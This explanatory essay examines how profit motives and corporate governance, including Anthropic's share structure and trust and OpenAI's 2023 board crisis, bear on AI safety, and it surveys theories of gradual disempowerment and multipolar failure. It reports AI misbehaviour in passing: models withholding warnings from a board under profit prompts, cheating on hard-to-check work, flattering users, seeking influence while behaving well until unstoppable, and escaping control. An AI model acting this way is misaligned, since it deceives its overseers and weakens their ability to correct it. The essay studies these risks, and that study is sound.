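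Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which it offered them to investors, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
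| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

The founders' single F share lets them choose the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic warns buyers of A shares that they will generally be unable to affect any vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the F share's vote follows the split among the A shares.

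The trust's majority is less secure than it appears in the table. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the trust needs a board committee's approval to appoint one of its four directors, or to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The committee can refuse and put the question to the employees. The trust therefore fully controls only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

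One of the trust's four board seats was also vacant in October, which left three directors the trust had chosen and three others. loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force before the flotation. The trust's founding agreement was not public.

This arrangement shields Anthropic from outside shareholders but gives the public less protection from the company itself. Founders who can ignore the stock market may use that freedom to pursue safety or growth. Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled most of Facebook's shareholder votes, yet he declined to extend a fix for harmful content if it materially reduced engagement. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which weakens their financial motive but does not reduce their ambition or rivalry.

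### Pressure from staff and suppliers

The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people by taking votes away from ordinary shareholders. Hart and Zingales's "amoral drift" happens when shareholders sell to a bidder who cares only about money. But an AI company depends at least as much on scarce researchers and on the technology firms that supply its computing power as it does on shareholders. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders" if they also own stakes in the company's future profits, and removing shareholders' votes does nothing to restrain them.

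OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows the power of employees and investors. The nonprofit's board used its undisputed authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back in four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Anthropic's structure now gives employees a formal vote in some disputes with the trust. The chapter considers employees a danger to the mission, so this vote could let them help decide who oversees it. But they might equally use it to defend the mission, since many people join such companies because they care about safety.

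The chapter also discusses who would make sure Anthropic's trustees do their job. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might sue if the trustees cost them money, but they have little reason to sue if the trustees allow something unsafe and profitable.

Weiss makes a related point about informal power. Even trustees who share the public's interests exactly may give way to a supplier of money or computing power if the company would otherwise fail. They may also know less about the technology than the founders, and so miss dangers the founders would have seen.

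Profit caps have another drawback, in his view, because they change how investors feel about risk. For example, a slow, careful strategy might give an investor a one-in-ten chance of £1 billion, while a hasty one gives her £60 million for certain. Without a cap, the careful strategy is worth £100 million on average, so she prefers it. If a cap limits her to £50 million, the careful strategy is worth only £5 million on average, so she prefers the hasty one, which still pays £50 million. Caps also have little effect on a technology firm that invested mainly to get early access to AI.

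### Decisions on record and guesses about motive

Evidence that AI developers are under commercial pressure doesn't show that the pressure changed a safety decision. An independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, though the affair is often told as a victory of profit over safety. One of the directors involved said the aim of the dismissal was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Staff and investors were able to reverse the board's decision, but the record doesn't show that the decision was about safety, or that employees acted to protect their shares rather than out of loyalty to Altman.

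OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, which is closer to what critics describe, but it did not say in its account that managers weighed revenue against those doubts. Facebook's internal memo about engagement is more direct evidence than either case, because it records the trade-off that the chief executive refused to make.

Anthropic's filing offers some evidence about the effect of rivals. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will adopt one part of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposal, evaluators embedded in AI companies, but wants the rest to apply across the industry. He also reads it as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development. If he is right, competition limits the precautions that Anthropic will take alone. This is a stated policy, though, not a case of managers dropping a precaution they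 had already adopted.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's IPO filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to anyone else. Much of this is explained by the filing's legal purpose, which is to warn people who might buy the company's shares. The filing is poor evidence of what managers say to each other about a dangerous model.

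Resignations need similar care. An employee who leaves in protest may know a great deal and gives up money to speak out, but a general complaint about commercial culture doesn't identify a decision that would have been different without commercial pressure. A company's reply that it takes safety seriously doesn't settle the matter either. Outsiders would learn more from dated test results and the minutes of the meeting where a release was approved, but Aprill points out that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

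### Safety that customers pay for

Commercial pressure can also make AI safer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models once answered almost any question, even a dangerous one, and have become much more cautious. Both companies were competing for customers during that time. Kreps wonders whether competition from less restrained Chinese models will lead them to relax these limits.

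Profit also pays for research. OpenAI turned to investors because it needed more money than its nonprofit could raise. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, far beyond what any charity could promise. A developer without such sums could still study safety, but it would struggle to do so on the most capable models or to influence how rivals build theirs. Weiss fears that unusual company structures may drive away the capital and talent that responsible development needs, leaving society worse off.

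This argument works best for faults that hurt the customer. A business won't keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its files, but it has less reason to pay extra for one that is harder for criminals to misuse against somebody else. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer £50 million in lost sales and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does £20 billion of damage to outsiders. The delay would prevent £200 million of damage on average, which is more than the lost sales. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would therefore wait. If lawsuits would recover only a tenth of the damage, waiting would save the developer just £20 million on average, and it would make more money by releasing the model without the extra testing.

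Strine's proposals would narrow that gap. He would hold companies liable for harm their AI causes even if nobody can prove carelessness, and he would not let them plead that they didn't understand how it worked. If the company at fault couldn't cover the damages, its parent companies would have to pay, and as a last resort its individual investors. Even this can't deter a company from risking damage far greater than all of them could pay for, so somebody needs the power to block releases that carry such a risk. OpenAI's safety committee has that power on paper. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule at Anthropic that leaves such decisions to its board.

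## Whether this is a safety problem or a political one

Legislatures and courts can decide who may block the release of an AI model, but finding out whether the model deceives the people who run it takes technical work. Hendrycks and colleagues raised both kinds of problem in their 2021 research agenda for machine learning safety. They warned that companies that don't solely pursue the public interest might choose the goals of powerful AI systems, and that under extreme automation GDP per person could drift further from what people value. They added that technical problems would remain even if society chose ideal goals, and devoted the rest of their alignment section to them.

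Others treat the safety and political views of the problem as competing. Some people who worry about superintelligence think bringing up corporations derails the discussion, while some critics of capitalism doubt that anyone can align AI without changing the economy first.

### How profit could change what AI systems do

A profit motive matters to AI safety only if it affects how AI systems behave or which ones exist. The simplest way this can happen is that a firm writes a profit goal into the prompt. Some models then pass fewer warnings to the board, as So found. The firm can easily reverse this by editing the prompt.

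Profit can also affect training, because developers reward what they can measure. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of clicks and watch time, which are easy to count, but optimising for them often works against users' wellbeing. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, attributes misbehaviour in current models mainly to how developers grade work that is hard to check. If a grader can't tell a finished job from one that only looks finished, training rewards both. A company in a hurry may grade less carefully, but a public laboratory would also have to grade work that is hard to check.

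Companies also choose which systems to build. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "tool AI", which people use to solve a specific problem, such as AlphaFold for predicting the shapes of proteins, from "agentic AI", which makes decisions on their behalf. An employer who wants to save a salary will pay more for an agent that does the whole job than for a tool that somebody still has to operate. So even if every agent does exactly what its buyer asks, developers have a reason to build agents, which are harder to control than tools.

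The same pressure can affect how carefully a company builds its products. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. In their account, Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with competitors and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

Finally, firms can save money by replacing staff with AI, including staff who might have refused an order. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that explicit prohibitions made language models less likely to carry out unethical instructions but usually didn't fully prevent this. Catalini and colleagues argue that experts learn their trade by doing routine work early in their careers, so firms that automate this work will later have fewer people who can check what AI does.

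### Disasters that no single company causes

Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI from human feedback, described a catastrophe without a villain in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning helps most with goals that people can measure quickly, so it is easier to train a system to persuade somebody than to help her work out what is true. Companies would at first profit by creating real value for customers, but more and more of their profit would later come from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. People would fix the worst cases until the system became too complicated for them to understand.

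Besides profit, Christiano's examples include police forces that reduce complaints by suppressing them and legislators who pass laws that only seem to solve problems. A country without shareholders could have both problems. He presented all this as the result of failing to solve "intent alignment", which roughly means getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. He also feared that training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would perform well in training to gain more influence, and it might behave well until people could no longer stop it. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce one.

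The AI researcher Andrew Critch put more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies end up trading mostly with each other, forming what he calls a "production web". Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

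Critch tells the story three times, changing which jobs are automated first and whether the banks adapt, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Aligning or shutting down a single AI system or company may therefore change little. He recommends building AI systems that are strongly opposed to pushing people aside, and reducing the pressure to compete.

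It isn't obvious why companies that served their shareholders would let them starve. One possible reason is that competition pushes boards to delegate more than they want to. Suppose one board meets every day with the AI that runs its company, while a rival's board meets with its AI once a year. The rival closes deals faster, so the first board gives up its daily meetings, although both boards would rather have kept them. Each AI has followed its instructions, yet neither board knows what its company is doing. But Critch also writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, so some of his AI systems may never have been faithful to their owners. If so, better operator alignment would prevent part of the disaster, and agreements between companies or governments would have to prevent the rest.

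### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about staff from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Cafés sell coffee to people because they have money, which most of them have because somebody needs their labour.

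If AI did most of the work, this support would weaken. Governments would collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages, so they would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. A government with automated forces also wouldn't need the consent of police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Neither outcome requires an AI to plot against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

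Oil states are their existing example of governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the tokens AI models process, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich countries whose citizens have little political power, so they better illustrate the milder outcome. A government that relied on the proposed tax would depend on AI for its revenue, which is the condition the paper warns about. Lawmakers would therefore have to guarantee citizens a share of the money while citizens still had the power to insist on it.

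The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this kind of scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, perhaps causing upheaval before the technology itself does. He uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they say much less about what might strengthen the opposition, so their scenario is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

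*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, offers a political answer. It argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. This would work as long as governments have to respect the vote, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

### The post-growth answer

O'Neill and colleagues want to change the economy itself. They argue that if an economy isn't aligned with human wellbeing and the environment, the AI that companies build in it is unlikely to be either. They take their remedies from post-growth economics, which objects to making GDP growth the goal of rich countries:

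- Give AI several thresholds to meet instead of one quantity to maximise, an approach called satisficing. The thresholds would come from Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which combines minimum standards for things like health and education with limits on environmental damage.
- Cap the energy that data centres use, or tax the damage they do.
- Turn the leading AI laboratories into non-profits with collective ownership, nationalise them, or set up an international laboratory modelled on CERN.
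- Prefer tools to agents.
- Use the gains from AI to guarantee people socially useful jobs.

Satisficing would help the firm by the river. If its owner requires at least 50 of its 100 units of effort for output and at least 40 for the river, welfare (√q + √c) stays above 14, close to the maximum, instead of falling to 10. But thresholds protect only what somebody thought to list. If noisy machines made both targets easier to meet, the firm could run them all night and still comply.

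O'Neill and colleagues also say that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to growth would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. As with O'Reilly's argument, this doesn't follow, because an AI can serve a company's goal without sharing it.

Many economists would also reject the diagnosis. Catalini and colleagues blame the unpriced risks of unchecked AI work. They propose making firms liable for those risks and funding better checking as a public good, and they expect enormous growth if this works. O'Neill and colleagues propose taxes on environmental damage, which work whether the economy is growing or shrinking, so a reader could accept some of their remedies without giving up growth.

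Growth also did much to reduce poverty in China. Post-growth economists reply that they object only to pursuing growth in rich countries, where they say extra income adds little to wellbeing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's earlier work had suggested such a limit, but in 2023 he and two colleagues found that happiness kept rising with income for most of the Americans they studied. Poor countries also earn part of their income by selling to rich ones.

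Anyone who wants to rely less on markets has to address the failure of Soviet planning. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could remove the computational obstacle to planning. It could work out how to meet people's needs through public services, and citizens could choose among its proposals by direct vote. But Soviet planners also had bad information, because managers hid how much their factories could produce, and more computing power wouldn't fix that. Citizens would also have to trust the AI's account of what they needed and what each proposal would do, so this remedy for misalignment requires an AI that is already aligned.

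### Disputes that engineering can't settle

Suppose an AI system saves a firm £3 million a year by doing the work of 100 people. The firm could pay the money to shareholders, cut its prices or support the people it dismissed. Engineers can make the system work under any of these arrangements, but they can't test which one is fair. People who disagree about that have different values, and calling one side's answer "safe" won't persuade the other.

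A wide definition of safety could also distract from technical work. If safety covered inequality, a company asked whether its model deceives people might point to its fund for retraining workers. But a narrow definition lets a company call a model safe even when the model reliably finds borrowers who will run up late fees.

Critch and Stuart Russell avoid this choice in *TASRA* (2023) by sorting large-scale harms from AI according to whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they intended harm. Harm from a system that no one group is accountable for creating belongs in one category, and states' use of AI as a weapon in another. Critch and Russell argue that harms from deliberate misuse, and from unexpected interactions between many AI systems, need technical and political solutions together. Their scheme lets readers ask who could prevent a harm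 without first deciding whether to call it a safety problem.

### What a change of owner would fix

We can test how much a failure depends on the profit motive by imagining that a non-profit or a government had built the same AI. If the failure would not have happened, the profit motive was probably necessary for it. The entries in the table are judgements, not measurements.

| Failure | Built by a non-profit | Built by a government |
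|---|---|---|
| A prompt tells the model to put profit first | Mostly vanishes | Vanishes |
| The model steers users towards sponsors | Shrinks, if it still needs revenue | Vanishes, if taxes pay for it |
| Developers rush a release to beat rivals | Shrinks | Remains, if other states compete |
| User ratings teach the model to flatter | Shrinks at most | Shrinks at most |
| The model cheats on work that is hard to check | Remains | Remains |
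| A very capable model escapes human control | Remains | Remains |
| AI replaces staff who might have refused | Remains | Remains, and could get worse |
| Most people lose their income from work | Shrinks, if it shares the gains | Shrinks, if voters can insist |

The failures that disappear are those most closely tied to a sale, and even these may return in another form. A public agency could tell its model to cut waiting times, for example, and So's trials suggest that ordinary goals such as efficiency can affect a model's judgement about as much as profit does.

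Studies of American hospitals give some support to the view that the problem usually shrinks in non-profits. Expensive pneumonia diagnoses rose less in non-profit hospitals than in for-profit ones, although California's private non-profits pursued profitable patients just as eagerly as for-profits did. Non-profit status may make even less difference when an organisation depends on investors. For example, a non-profit controlled OpenAI when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

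Government ownership doesn't end the race either. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to hand more decisions to AI because states that rely on people could fall behind in defence and economic development. Jedlička notes that American officials see AI as critical to military dominance, and that China is putting vast resources into it, partly for military ends. An international laboratory would end the race only among the countries that joined. Governments also command police and armies, so a bad government could do more damage with an obedient AI than a bad company could.

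A failure can be possible under every owner but more likely under some. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a hidden fault that would let it escape control, and six more months of testing would find half of such faults. An owner who waits cuts the risk to 1%. The fault is technical whoever owns the model, but rules and incentives affect whether anyone looks long enough to find it. The test therefore shows that removing profit wouldn't be enough to prevent the failures in the "remains" rows, but not that profit is irrelevant to them.

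### Better obedience and worse results

In a middle position, operator alignment is an engineering problem and social alignment is partly a political one, but improving operator alignment can make social alignment worse. Suppose people give an AI system 1,000 useful orders and 100 harmful ones, and it carries out 60% of each. If engineers raise that rate to 95%, the system completes 950 useful tasks instead of 600, but also 95 harmful ones instead of 60. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad the harmful orders are. Engineers could train the system to refuse them, but somebody has to decide which orders count as harmful, and a lender and its borrowers may disagree.

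Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply this reasoning to catastrophes. They think misaligned AI with general human-level abilities could cause a catastrophe by itself, and aligned AI could help people cause one deliberately. In their view, many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, though an alignment method could in principle leave that risk unchanged. They recommend making models harder to manipulate, keeping control over models that may be misaligned and, above all, good governance.

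LaCroix goes further, arguing that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance. A system can go wrong because its objective is faulty, because people can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some people by disadvantaging others. Fixing one fault can worsen another. For example, consulting more of the people a system affects makes its objective harder to write down. He would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed, and he wants safety boards, audits and public consultation used to revisit these questions. He also expects alignment to get harder as AI becomes more general. AlphaFold was comparatively easy to align because it has one well-defined task and affects few people directly.

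LaCroix is right that no objective can settle whose interests come first, but governance can't replace engineering. A regulator can order an audit for deception, but the audit is useless until someone invents a test that detects deception.

Political safeguards may come to depend even more on technical ones. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers the hope that laws will protect people from a much more capable AI, whatever it values. Either another AI would have to enforce those laws, in which case its values would matter, or developers would have to build the constraint into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Ordinary commercial models can still be controlled without either, because a court can fine the company and an engineer can switch the model off. That would change if an AI could prevent both.
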